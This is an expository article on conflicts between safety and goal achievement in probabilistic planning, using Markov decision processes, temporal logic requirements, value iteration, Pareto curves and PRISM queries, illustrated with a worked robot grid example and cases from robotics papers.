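# Conflicts between safety and goal achievement in probabilistic planning

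## What does it mean for a plan to be safe, or to reach its goal, with a given probability?

Probabilistic planning is the problem of choosing actions for an agent when an action can have several outcomes and the planner knows how likely each one is. A robot's wheels may slip, or a person may step in front of it, so even a careful plan may fail. Many agents have to avoid a hazard as well as reach a goal, so it matters both how likely the agent is to stay out of the hazard and how likely it is to reach the goal. Sometimes no plan maximizes both probabilities, and raising the chance of reaching the goal means lowering the chance of staying safe.

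The exact treatment of this conflict comes largely from probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification in which software checks a model of a random system against a requirement written in logic. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when the main concern was whether randomised algorithms were correct. It also describes a later shift, most visible in robotics, from checking finished systems towards computing controllers that satisfy a requirement by construction.

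### Models, policies and runs

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a set of actions, some or all of which are available in each state. A function δ gives the probability δ(s, a)(s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached s. Labels such as "hazard" mark the states that matter.

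A policy, written σ, specifies how the agent chooses actions in an MDP. *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2013) gives a general definition, in which a policy maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the available actions, so it may use memory and may choose actions at random. (The paper uses the term "strategy"; others use "scheduler" or "adversary".) A memoryless deterministic policy assigns one action to each state.

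A run is an infinite sequence s0, a0, s1, a1, s2, … in which every step has positive probability. Under a given policy only chance remains, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain. The probability that a run begins with a particular finite history is then a product over its steps:

Pr(s0 a0 s1 … sn) = ∏ σ(history up to si)(ai) · δ(si, ai)(si+1), for i = 0, …, n−1.

A single infinite run often has probability 0, so Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, assign probabilities to sets of runs. They take all runs that share a finite beginning, give that set the probability of the beginning, and extend the measure to unions and complements of such sets. One of their examples is a three-state chain with a run that repeats the same cycle forever. Each repetition multiplies the probability by 0.15, so in the limit the run has probability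 0, even though the model allows it. For the same reason, a policy can reach its goal with probability 1 and still have possible runs that never get there.

### Writing the requirements down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for properties of runs. Three of its formulas, and one operator that attaches a probability to them, cover most of what a planner needs for hazards and goals:

- **G ¬hazard**: the run never enters a hazard.
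- **F goal**: the run reaches a goal state at some time.
- **GF goal**: the run returns to a goal state again and again, forever.
- **P≥p[ψ]**: the runs that satisfy the formula ψ have a total probability of at least p.

A policy's safety probability is the probability of G ¬hazard. Its goal probability is the probability of F goal for a task such as a delivery, or of GF goal for a task such as a patrol. The safety probability equals 1 minus the probability of ever reaching the hazard, because G ¬hazard is the negation of F hazard. Maximising safety is therefore the same computation as minimising the probability of reaching the hazard.

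*Probabilistic Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Robot Navigation* (Parker, 2015) describes two uses of a bound on a probability. Verification checks whether the bound holds under every policy, while synthesis finds one policy under which it holds. Both can be solved by finding the highest or lowest probability that any policy can achieve. For example, if the highest achievable probability of F goal is 0.5, then every policy satisfies P≤0.6[F goal] and some policy satisfies P≥0.4[F goal].

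If a run violates a safety property such as G ¬hazard, some finite part of the run already contains the forbidden state, and nothing later can undo that. With a liveness property such as F goal or GF goal, no finite part of a run can prove failure, because the run could still continue in a way that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this contrast and proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

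Definitions of success vary more in whether a finite observation can settle them. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that a monitor watching for F goal (the goal is eventually reached) can stop with a "yes" as soon as the goal appears. However, no finite observation can confirm or refute GF goal (the goal is reached infinitely often).

The definitions range over all sequences of states, including those that a particular MDP rules out. But if the agent enters a non-goal state that it cannot leave, a planner that knows the MDP can tell after finitely many steps that the agent can no longer reach the goal.

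The contrast also makes a probability of 1 a stronger guarantee for safety than for reaching the goal. An unsafe run enters the hazard after finitely many steps, and that finite sequence of steps has positive probability, so a plan that is safe with probability 1 has no unsafe runs.

### A robot on a 3×2 grid

Kwiatkowska and Parker illustrate their methods with a robot that crosses terrain divided into six sections. From left to right, the top row is s0, s1, s2 and the bottom row is s3, s4, s5. The robot starts in s0. Obstacles block some moves and make others unreliable.

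| State | Label | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | start | east | s1 with 0.6, s0 with 0.4 |
| s0 | start | south | s3 with 0.8, s1 with 0.1, s4 with 0.1 |
| s1 | hazard | east | s2 |
| s1 | hazard | south | s4 with 0.5, s2 with 0.5 |
| s2 | goal2 | stuck | s2 |
| s3 | goal2 | stuck | s3 |
| s4 | none | east | s5 |
| s4 | none | west | s3 with 0.6, s4 with 0.4 |
| s5 | goal1 | west | s4 |
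| s5 | goal1 | north | s2 with 0.9, s5 with 0.1 |

States s2 and s3 are traps, where the only action is "stuck". They are labeled goal2, so in some tasks the robot should end up in a trap. The relevant goal for the conflict with safety is goal1, in the bottom right corner.

Kwiatkowska and Parker report that the best chance of reaching goal2 is 0.8 within one move, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three, and the table can be checked against these values. Going south on the first move reaches s3 with probability 0.8. A second move adds 0.1 (through s1 and then east) and 0.1 × 0.6 (through s4 and then west), which makes 0.96. With three moves, the robot does better to go east from s4 and then north from s5, which replaces 0.1 × 0.6 with 0.1 × 0.9 and makes the total 0.99.

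The check is worth making because a runnable version of the model has different transition probabilities. In the code of *Robot navigation*, a tutorial for the model checker PRISM, going south from s0 leads to s3 with probability 0.5, to s1 with probability 0.1 and to s4 with probability 0.4. The best chance of reaching goal1 is 0.5 in both versions, so a reader who runs only the tutorial's first query will not notice the difference. Other results do change, including the probability of reaching the goal by going south, which rises from 0.15 to 0.45.

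### The two optima by hand

The robot can enter the hazard s1 only from s0, so once it is in s3 or s4 it can never enter s1. Going south from s0 leads to s1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state from which the robot cannot reach s1, so the probability of staying safe is 0.9.

Going east can only lower the safety probability. Each attempt enters the hazard with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot in s0 with probability 0.4. A policy that tries east n times before it turns south has a safety probability of 0.4ⁿ × 0.9, so a single attempt reduces it to 0.36. The safety probability of a policy that chooses randomly among these plans is a weighted average of theirs, so no policy can exceed 0.9.

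For goal1, work backwards from s5. The chance of success is 1 in s5 itself, 1 in s4 (go east), and 0 in the traps. In s1, east leads straight into a trap, while south reaches s4 half the time, so the best chance there is 0.5. That leaves s0. South succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. If the robot keeps going east instead, its chance x satisfies

x = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4x,

because with probability 0.4 it is back where it started. The solution is x = 0.5. The best way to goal1 is to go east, through the hazard.

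### Value iteration

On six states the backward argument fits on a napkin. For larger models a computer needs a procedure that copes with loops, and value iteration is the usual one. It is the method of choice in most modern tools because it scales well in practice, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Let V(s) stand for the best probability of reaching the goal from state s. Then V is 1 at the goal, 0 wherever the goal is out of reach, and everywhere else

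V(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′), summed over next states s′.

The procedure starts with V = 1 at the goal and 0 in all other states, evaluates the right-hand side with these values to get the new V, and repeats. After k rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within k moves. The values never decrease between rounds, and they approach the true optimum from below.

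The lower values alone do not tell a program when to stop. Until about a decade ago, as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) recounts, value iteration in popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule. The remedy is to run a second sequence from above, which starts at 1 everywhere except in the states from which the goal is out of reach. The truth lies between the two, and the program can stop once the gap is small enough. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) attaches a condition: the upper values are sure to converge only if the model has no further region, apart from the goal and the hopeless states, where the agent could circle forever. The grid meets it for goal1. These are the bounds at s0:

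| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound | Best action for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | tie |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | south |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.58 | east |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.532 | east |
| 5 | 0.4744 | 0.5128 | east |
| 6 | 0.4898 | 0.5051 | east |

With two moves left, south is the better choice because s0 → s4 → s5 is the only route short enough. From the third round on, east is better, and each round multiplies the error of the lower bound by 0.4, the probability that the robot fails to leave s0.

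The same procedure works for safety if we replace the goal with the hazard and the maximum with a minimum. It converges after one round. The smallest chance of ever entering s1 is min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1, so the best safety probability is again 0.9.

A model checker's precision setting can change the probability it computes. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show this in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for another model checker, Storm. They model a children's board game in which the players must gather all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best winning probability is 0.6314, but the computed value drops to 0.5815 when they loosen the precision from one in a million to 0.1.

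For a single reachability objective with no deadline, some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal. The planner can usually find it by taking the best action in each state according to the final values. This can fail for maximum probabilities, because an action that leads back to the same state can have the same value as one that makes progress.

### The south policy and the east policy

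A policy that is optimal for one objective also meets the other with some probability, but the optimisation neither maximises nor constrains that probability. To calculate it, the planner keeps the policy unchanged and evaluates the resulting Markov chain against the second formula. Volk and colleagues do this in the board game, where the optimal policy for winning picks all the cherries with probability 0.7726, compared with 0.9121 for a policy that aims only at the cherries.

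We define two policies on the grid that differ only in s0, where the south policy goes south and the east policy goes east. Both go south in s1, east in s4, and west in s5. Only four kinds of run have positive probability under the south policy.

| Run under the south policy | Probability | Safe? | Reaches goal1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, s3, s3, … | 0.8 | yes | no |
| s0, s4, s5, s4, s5, … | 0.1 | yes | yes |
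| s0, s1, s4, s5, s4, … | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | no | yes |
| s0, s1, s2, s2, … | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | no | no |

The probabilities in the safe rows add up to 0.9, and those in the successful rows add up to 0.15. A third of that 0.15 comes from runs that entered the hazard and went on to reach the goal. The choices after the first move also matter, but only for reaching the goal. A robot that goes south in s0, east in s1 and west in s4 is also safe with probability 0.9, but it never reaches goal1.

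Under the east policy, the robot repeats its attempt until it leaves s0, and the only way out is into the hazard, s1. The probability that it is still in s0 after n attempts is 0.4ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the safety probability is 0. A run that stays in s0 forever is possible and safe, but has probability 0. From s1, the robot reaches s4 and then s5 with probability 0.5. Summing over the number of failed attempts to leave s0, the probability of reaching s5 is 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, the value found above.

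Both policies move back and forth between s5 and s4 after reaching goal1, so every run that satisfies F goal1 also satisfies GF goal1, and the probabilities are the same for either version of the task. The south policy stays safe with probability 0.9 and achieves the goal with probability 0.15, while the east policy has probabilities of 0 and 0.5. Kwiatkowska and Parker plot these two pairs as the ends of the grid's Pareto curve, the set of achievable pairs in which neither probability can rise without the other falling.

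## Why can reaching a goal make a plan less safe?

The south policy and the east policy differ in a single action, yet one is safe with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0. Gaps like this usually have causes visible on the map: a hazard on the most likely route, movement that sometimes goes wrong, a trap on the safe side, or a long stretch near danger. We can see how much each contributes by changing one feature of the 3×2 grid at a time. Pairs of probabilities below are written as (safety, goal).

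### A hazard on the likeliest route

Going east from s0 eventually leads into s1, from where the robot can still reach goal1 with probability 0.5. If the robot has gone south and stayed safe, it is in s3 with probability 0.8/0.9 and in s4 with probability 0.1/0.9, so its chance of success is about 0.11. The robot is therefore more than four times as likely to succeed if it enters the hazard as if it avoids it.

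This only works because the run continues after the hazard. If s1 ended the run, the east policy would give (0, 0) and the south policy (0.9, 0.1), so south would be best at both. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), by contrast, assume in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* that a system never leaves a hazard once it has entered. A hazard is then never a shortcut, so any conflict must have another cause.

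### Unreliable movement

Even the safer action, south, slips into s1 with probability 0.1. If the slip led to s4 instead, the south policy would give (1, 0.2), while the east policy would still give (0, 0.5). The slip into s1 therefore limits how safe the robot can be, but safety and reaching the goal would conflict even without it.

A slip can also carry a robot into a hazard that is not next to it. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives an example in which a robot crosses a 6×6 grid towards a flag, and each move overshoots by one cell with probability 0.2. The planner receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the flag and a penalty of only 5 for a collision. In one of the resulting runs, the robot overshoots twice in the top row and hits an obstacle that was two cells away when it began its second move. To rule out such collisions, the robot must not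 move towards an obstacle two cells away.

Which route is safest can depend on how the planner measures safety. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) study a robot on a 7×7 grid with a wall in the middle and ground that gets more slippery towards the unsafe edges, especially on the left. They look for the policy most likely to keep the robot out of positions where it has less than a 0.6 chance of avoiding the edges until it reaches its goal. That policy enters the corridor on the right and tries to stay in one column. On average, this route has a higher risk of ending in an unsafe state, but it is less likely to lead through very risky positions.

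### A trap on the safe side

South usually ends in s3, where the robot is safe forever but can never reach goal1. Planning researchers call such a state a dead end. If s3 had an exit to s4 instead of the action "stuck", the 0.8 that now counts only towards safety would also count towards the goal, and the south policy would give (0.9, 0.95). This is better than the east policy on both measures, and no policy could do better on either, so the conflict would disappear. This is the only change tried so far that makes the safe direction also the best way to the goal without changing the hazard.

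### Length of exposure

A small risk per step adds up over a long route. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving along a line. A slow step covers one cell with a 0.05 probability of failure, and a fast step covers two cells with a 0.3 probability of failure. A failure stops the robot, but a robot that fails on its last step still counts as having arrived.

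The robot has the best chance of arriving from a distance of g cells if it moves slowly until two cells remain and then takes one fast step. That chance is 0.95^(g−2), which is 0.86 for five cells, 0.40 for 20 and 0.09 for 50.

If we count every failure as unsafe, this robot also faces a conflict between safety and reaching the goal. With five cells to go, taking only slow steps gives a safety probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and an arrival probability of 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. Making the last step fast raises the arrival probability to 0.86 but lowers the safety probability to 0.95³ × 0.7 ≈ 0.60. A patrol that takes the same risk on every lap forever has a safety probability of 0.

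A route's safety depends on both the number of steps and the risk of each step, so a longer route can be safer. Three steps with a risk of 0.1 each give a safety probability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A ten-step detour is safer if its risk per step is below about 0.031. *Robust Combination of Local Controllers* (2013) points out that the shortest path is often risky because it usually runs very close to obstacles and almost touches corners.

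*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) compares routes for a solar-powered rover. In a plan that ignores risk, the probability of failure peaks at 23% near the first waypoint, where the rover may run low on energy far from sunlight. Limiting that probability to 2% everywhere makes the route about half a kilometre longer.

Such a detour makes the route longer. The extra distance reduces the chance of reaching the goal only if something, such as a deadline or a battery, limits how far the robot can go. If an accident would end the journey, the detour may even make the robot more likely to arrive.

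### The conflict depends on where the robot starts

On the grid, the conflict exists only in s0.

| Starting state | Best safety probability | Best goal probability | Can one policy achieve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
| s1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| s2 or s3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| s4 or s5 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Once the robot has left s0, it can pursue the goal without further loss of safety. From s4 it can reach goal1 with probability 1 and without risk, since only s0 leads into the hazard. In s2 and s3 the robot has no choices left. A run that starts in s1 is already unsafe, so only the goal matters.

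For each safety level δ, Omidi and colleagues collect the starting states from which some policy stays safe with probability at least δ. On the grid, the set for δ = 1 is {s2, s3, s4, s5}, and the set also includes s0 when δ is 0.9 or lower. They also prove that a single policy achieves the highest possible safety probability from every starting state.

That convenience can disappear when a plan must perform as well as possible within a limit on risk. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that the best policy then generally depends on the starting state. Their example is a 6×6 grid with error states along the left and bottom edges, where a move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. One goal is beside the error states and the other is in the opposite corner. The reward for reaching a goal shrinks by a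 tenth with every step, so the conflict is between risk and speed.

The policy with the highest reward exceeds the risk limit of 0.13 from only two cells, both next to the error states. The policy with the lowest risk stays below the limit from every cell that is not an error state. For instance, under this policy, a robot in cell (3, 3) heads for the farther goal, although the other is much closer. This caution lowers the average reward over all starting cells only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.442.

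### What happens when the robot may stay put

If s0 also has an action "stay" that leaves the robot there with certainty, a robot that always stays is never in danger and never reaches goal1, so its pair is (1, 0). Always staying is then the safest plan.

Going south instead lowers the safety probability by 0.1 and raises the goal probability by 0.15. To raise the goal probability further, the robot has to use the east action. Suppose it picks a policy at random at the start, east with probability 1/9 and south otherwise. Its safety probability is 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8, and its goal probability is 8/9 × 0.15 + 1/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.189. Giving up the second 0.1 of safety therefore raises the goal probability by only about 0.039, roughly a quarter of the first gain. Each further 0.1 given up adds the same amount, until safety reaches 0 and the goal probability reaches 0.5.

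The first 0.1 is a favorable trade because most of the runs in which going south succeeds never enter the hazard. After that, the robot can succeed more often only by going east more often, which replaces both safe successes and safe failures with visits to s1. The slip that mattered little before is now the only reason to stay, because going south would not reduce safety if the slip led to s4 instead of s1.

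Along the Pareto curve, the amount of safety given up for each further gain in the chance of success can rise but never fall. Suppose that south gave only (0.9, 0.04). Giving up the first 0.1 of safety would then add 0.04 to the chance of success, and giving up each later 0.1 would add more. But a robot that stays with probability 0.9 and follows the east policy with probability 0.1 would achieve (0.9, 0.05), so nobody would choose south. A planner can reach every point on the line between two policies' pairs by choosing randomly between the policies, so any policy below such a line is not on the curve.

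*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of the same pattern without any hazard. An agent wants to reach two targets and has three actions, which reach them with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8). Lowering the probability of reaching the first target from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the probability of reaching the second from 0 to 0.5, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0 raises the second only from 0.5 to 0.8.

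When a system has only two options, the trade-off between safety and reaching the goal has a constant rate. Omidi and colleagues describe a system that can either wait in complete safety or keep trying until it reaches the goal or a hazard. If an attempt that reaches one of the two has a 0.2 probability of reaching the hazard, a system that keeps trying has a 0.8 probability of staying safe and a 0.8 probability of reaching the goal, compared with 1 and 0 for waiting. Each 0.1 reduction in the probability of staying safe therefore raises the probability of reaching the goal by 0.4.

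### A real conflict or just a bad policy

A safe policy may have a low goal probability even though an equally safe policy has a higher one. For example, a robot that goes south in s0 but east in s1 is safe with probability 0.9, like the south policy. However, whenever it slips into s1, it continues into the trap s2, so it reaches goal1 only through s4, with probability 0.10. Going south in s1 instead raises the goal probability to 0.15 and keeps the safety probability at 0.9.

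In the terms of Etessami and colleagues, the better pair dominates the worse one, meaning that it is at least as high in both probabilities and higher in one. A conflict is real when no single policy achieves both maxima. On the original grid, the best goal probability among policies with a safety probability of 0.9 is 0.15, below the overall maximum of 0.5, so the conflict is real. But anyone who compared the east policy with the badly chosen one would wrongly conclude that caution lowers the goal probability by 0.4 rather than 0.35.

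Whether a policy is dominated also depends on which measures the planner uses. Verscht and colleagues judge their robot by its chance of arriving and the time it has left. By these measures, finishing with a fast step dominates moving slowly all the way. If the planner replaces time left with the chance of avoiding every failure, moving slowly all the way scores better on safety, and neither policy dominates the other.

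### A ship that can anchor before the port

Omidi and colleagues also compute the trade-off for a ship that has to reach a port on a river. An island lies straight ahead of the ship, and hitting the island or the edge of the river ends the voyage. The wind is random. On average it pushes the ship backwards at half the ship's speed, which prolongs the voyage, and sideways at three quarters of the ship's speed, towards the bank where the port lies. The port begins one grid cell from that bank. The ship can anchor in complete safety in a patch of shallow water before the island, but if it stays there, it never reaches the port.

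The planner maximizes the chance of reaching port while keeping the safety probability above a limit. Three limits give these results:

| Required safety | Actual safety | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits island or river edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

Here, too, each further gain in the chance of reaching port requires giving up more safety. Lowering the required safety from 0.95 to 0.925 raises that chance by 0.105, or about 0.042 for each 0.01 of safety given up. Between 0.742 and 0.675, each 0.01 given up raises it by only about 0.012. These figures are for a grid model whose probabilities come from 100 simulated gusts per position and steering angle, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for a ship in continuous water.

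The island and the wind make the voyage dangerous, but safety and success conflict only because the ship can anchor in the shallow water. In the last row of the table, the ship never anchors, so every voyage ends in port or in an accident, and the probability of safety equals the probability of success. Without the shallow water, this would be true of every policy, because no ship can hold its position forever in this wind. The policy most likely to reach port would then also be the safest.

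## How can safety and a goal be stated as one requirement or as two?

Under the east policy, the robot reaches goal1 in half of all runs, but all of those runs go through the hazard. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on the task. A planner can set one threshold for the probability that a run is safe and reaches the goal, or separate thresholds for the probability of staying safe and the probability of reaching the goal.

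### One probability or two

A joint requirement has the form P≥p[G ¬hazard ∧ GF goal1], which means that, with probability at least p, a run both avoids the hazard forever and keeps returning to goal1. Kwiatkowska and Parker look for a policy with a joint probability of at least 0.05 and find that the maximum is 0.1. The south policy achieves this maximum because one run in ten goes directly from s0 to s4 and then moves between s4 and s5. Trying east first cannot help, because the robot either enters the hazard or stays in s0.

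To compute the maximum, Parker pairs each position with a small memory of what the robot has done so far. Cell s4 then appears twice in the model, once for when the robot has stayed out of the hazard and once for when it has been in it. The robot can make the same moves in either case, but it can still satisfy the formula only if it has stayed out of the hazard.

If safety and the goal are stated as two requirements, P≥p[G ¬hazard] and P≥q[GF goal1], a single policy must satisfy both, but the runs that achieve the goal need not be the runs that avoid the hazard. Under the south policy, the goal is achieved with probability 0.15, but 0.05 of this comes from runs that pass through the hazard. The probability of achieving the goal without entering the hazard is therefore 0.1.

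| Policy | Safety | Goal | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| South policy | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| East policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| South in s0, east in s1, west in s4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| In s0, east with probability 0.32, otherwise south; then as in the south policy | 0.7 | 0.228 | 0.078 |

Each formulation leaves out information that the other provides. The joint probability is 0 for both the east policy and the policy that always ends in a trap, although one is never safe and the other is safe in nine runs out of ten. The randomised policy in the last row produces fewer safe successes than the south policy, and about two thirds of its successes come after a visit to the hazard, yet the separate probabilities make it look like the better way to the goal.

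The choice also affects whether safety and the goal conflict. On this grid, the south policy has both the highest safety probability and the highest joint probability, so a planner that maximizes only the joint probability gives up no safety. If the robot could stay in s0 with certainty, it would have to accept a 0.1 lower probability of safety to gain a 0.1 chance of reaching the goal safely.

A joint requirement makes sense when entering the hazard ruins the result, for example if a robot carries a sample that the hazard would contaminate. Separate requirements make sense when entering the hazard leaves the result intact but is harmful in itself. They also allow different thresholds, such as 0.99 for safety and 0.3 for the goal, whereas a joint threshold of 0.99 would require both probabilities to be at least 0.99.

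### Avoiding the hazard until the goal

A third formulation uses the LTL operator U ("until"). The formula ¬hazard U goal1 requires the robot to eventually reach goal1 and to stay out of the hazard until it does. It does not restrict what happens afterwards.

On the grid, the highest probability of ¬hazard U goal1 is 0.1, the same as for the joint requirement, because a robot that has reached s5 cannot return to s1. If the only way out of s5 led into s1, the maximum probability would still be 0.1 for the until-formula but would fall to 0 for the joint requirement.

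The until-formula is the right one when nothing that matters can happen after the robot reaches the goal, as with the traps s2 and s3. PRISM's robot tutorial has an exercise of this kind that uses the formula `!"hazard" U<=k "goal2"`, where k limits the number of moves. With Kwiatkowska and Parker's transition probabilities, the highest probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.8, 0.86 and 0.89 for one, two and three moves. Without the hazard condition, they are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.99. The difference of 0.1 from the second move onwards comes from the runs that enter s1.

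The formula also suits a task that ends on arrival, after which the robot receives a new task. Parker describes a service robot that has to visit one place while avoiding another, for example because it is crowded. Once the robot arrives, the first task no longer restricts where it goes.

Omidi and colleagues combine an until-type goal with a separate safety requirement. They maximize the probability of reaching the goal before the hazard, while keeping the probability of ever entering the hazard below a limit. If we apply this to the grid and require a safety probability of at least 0.7, the maximum is 0.1, achieved by the south policy. The limit doesn't change this result, because the south policy is already safer than required. If reaching the goal after entering the hazard also counts, the maximum under the same limit rises to 0.228.

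Their model also assumes that a system never leaves the goal once it has reached it, so reaching the goal before the hazard is the same as reaching the goal and never entering the hazard. In other systems the difference can be serious. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, study a drug that enters the blood and leaves the body through the kidneys. The treatment succeeds when the blood's total exposure to the drug over time reaches a threshold, but the concentration in the kidneys must never become toxic. When the exposure reaches its threshold, some of the drug in the blood has yet to reach the kidneys. An until-formula would therefore accept a dose that becomes toxic after the treatment has succeeded.

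Hirsch and colleagues solve this by first finding the states from which the controller can avoid toxic concentrations from then on. They count the goal as reached only in those states, then solve the usual until-problem. They prove that the result is exact even if disturbances work against the controller. Their theorem concerns guarantees over a fixed period, not probabilities. For an MDP in which the agent has to reach the goal only once, the equivalent is to weight each goal state by the highest probability of staying safe from there. On the altered grid, s5 has weight 0 because its only exit leads into the hazard.

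In longer formulas, it is easy to overlook when the safety condition of an until-formula stops applying. Parker's slides give the formula ¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ F zone4) for a robot that patrols zone 1 and then zone 4 without passing through zone 3. But by the definition of U, this formula forbids zone 3 only until the robot reaches zone 1, so the robot may cross zone 3 on its way to zone 4. The formula ¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ (¬zone3 U zone4)) adds a second until to keep the robot out of zone 3 for the whole trip.

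### Three kinds of query in PRISM

In PRISM 4.11, the keyword `multi` places separate requirements on one policy. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* explains that this changes the meaning of a probability bound. By itself, `P>=0.7 [ G !"hazard" ]` means that every policy is safe with probability at least 0.7, which is false on the grid because the east policy is less safe than that. Inside `multi`, the same bound means that some policy meets it together with the other requirements.

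*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) defines three types of query. An achievability query checks whether some policy meets all the thresholds. A numerical query leaves one threshold unspecified and finds the best value for it. A Pareto query leaves all of them unspecified and returns the Pareto curve. The table shows each type for the grid, with the joint requirement for comparison.

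| Type | PRISM query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | `Pmax=? [ (G !"hazard") & (G F "goal1") ]` | 0.1 |
| Achievability | `multi(P>=0.7 [ G !"hazard" ], P>=0.2 [ G F "goal1" ])` | true |
| Numerical | `multi(Pmax=? [ G F "goal1" ], P>=0.7 [ G !"hazard" ])` | 41/180 ≈ 0.228 |
| Pareto | `multi(Pmax=? [ G !"hazard" ], Pmax=? [ G F "goal1" ])` | the Pareto curve |

These answers hold for Kwiatkowska and Parker's transition probabilities. With the tutorial's probabilities, the joint and numerical answers become 0.4 and about 0.461.

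The answer to one numerical query also answers many achievability queries. Since 0.228 is the highest goal probability possible with a safety probability of at least 0.7, a goal threshold of 0.2 is achievable under this safety requirement, but a threshold of 0.25 is not.

Requirements can also contain "or" and "if". For example, a planner may want to know whether every policy with a safety probability of at least 0.7 has a goal probability of at most 0.25. Etessami and colleagues show how to answer such a question by searching for a counterexample, here a policy with a safety probability of at least 0.7 and a goal probability above 0.25. No such policy exists on the grid, so the statement is true. They can reduce any combination of probability bounds joined by "and", "or" and "not" to a set of achievability queries, some of which may have strict bounds. The number of queries may grow exponentially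 with the length of the combination.

### Limiting the risk in later states

All the requirements above measure risk once, from the starting state. A policy can therefore meet a strict safety threshold and still sometimes lead the agent into a state where an accident is almost certain, as long as this happens rarely enough. A nested requirement rules this out by placing one probability inside another:

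P≥p[G (P≥r[G ¬hazard])].

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) allows one probability requirement to be nested inside another. For example, a PCTL formula can require that, with probability at least p, the agent stays forever in states from which its chance of avoiding the hazard is at least r.

The safest policy may not be the best one for a nested requirement. Ohlmann and colleagues construct an MDP in which the safest policy avoids the hazard with probability 3/4, but its probability of staying in states with a safety probability of at least 7/12 is only 1/2, compared with 2/3 for another policy.

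A simpler model with the same numbers shows why. Suppose one action leads to a completely safe state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state where the agent has an even chance of entering the hazard. A second action leads to a completely safe state with probability 2/3 and otherwise straight into the hazard. The first action is safer overall, with a safety probability of 3/4 rather than 2/3. But half of its runs pass through a state with a safety probability of 1/2, which is below the limit of 7/12.

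It also matters which policy the inner probability refers to. Ohlmann and colleagues use a single policy throughout, so a state is acceptable only if the policy the agent actually follows is safe enough from there. Parker instead gives an example in which a robot may pass only through states from which some strategy, not necessarily the one it follows, would bring it back to base in an expected time of less than 2.

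On the grid, the two readings can give very different results. For example, when the robot follows the randomised policy that is safe with probability 0.7, the inner threshold r may be 0.8. If the inner probability can be computed under any policy, s0 is acceptable because the south policy is safe from there with probability 0.9. The robot then violates the requirement only by entering s1, and satisfies it with probability 0.7. If the inner probability must be computed under the policy in use, s0 is unacceptable and the robot satisfies the requirement with probability 0.

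Nested requirements are much harder to plan for than separate ones. A planner can find a suitable policy in polynomial time for any number of separate requirements to avoid hazards. It is an open question whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists for the whole safety fragment of PCTL. Ohlmann and colleagues therefore define a smaller fragment, continuing PCTL (CPCTL), which allows labels and their negations, "and", lower bounds on probabilities, and a restricted form of "weak until". The formula *a* W *b* holds if *a* holds until *b* does, or forever. In CPCTL, *a* must also still hold when *b* becomes true. Their algorithm, a form of value iteration, finds a policy whenever some policy would satisfy the formula with every probability threshold raised slightly.

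CPCTL can limit danger on the way to a goal, but it cannot require the agent to get there. In their experiments with slippery ground, Ohlmann and colleagues use the formula

P≥p[G (P≥0.6[¬edge W goal])]

and look for the highest possible p. A robot that stayed away from the edges forever without reaching the goal would satisfy it too. A planner that wants the robot to arrive needs a separate requirement for that.

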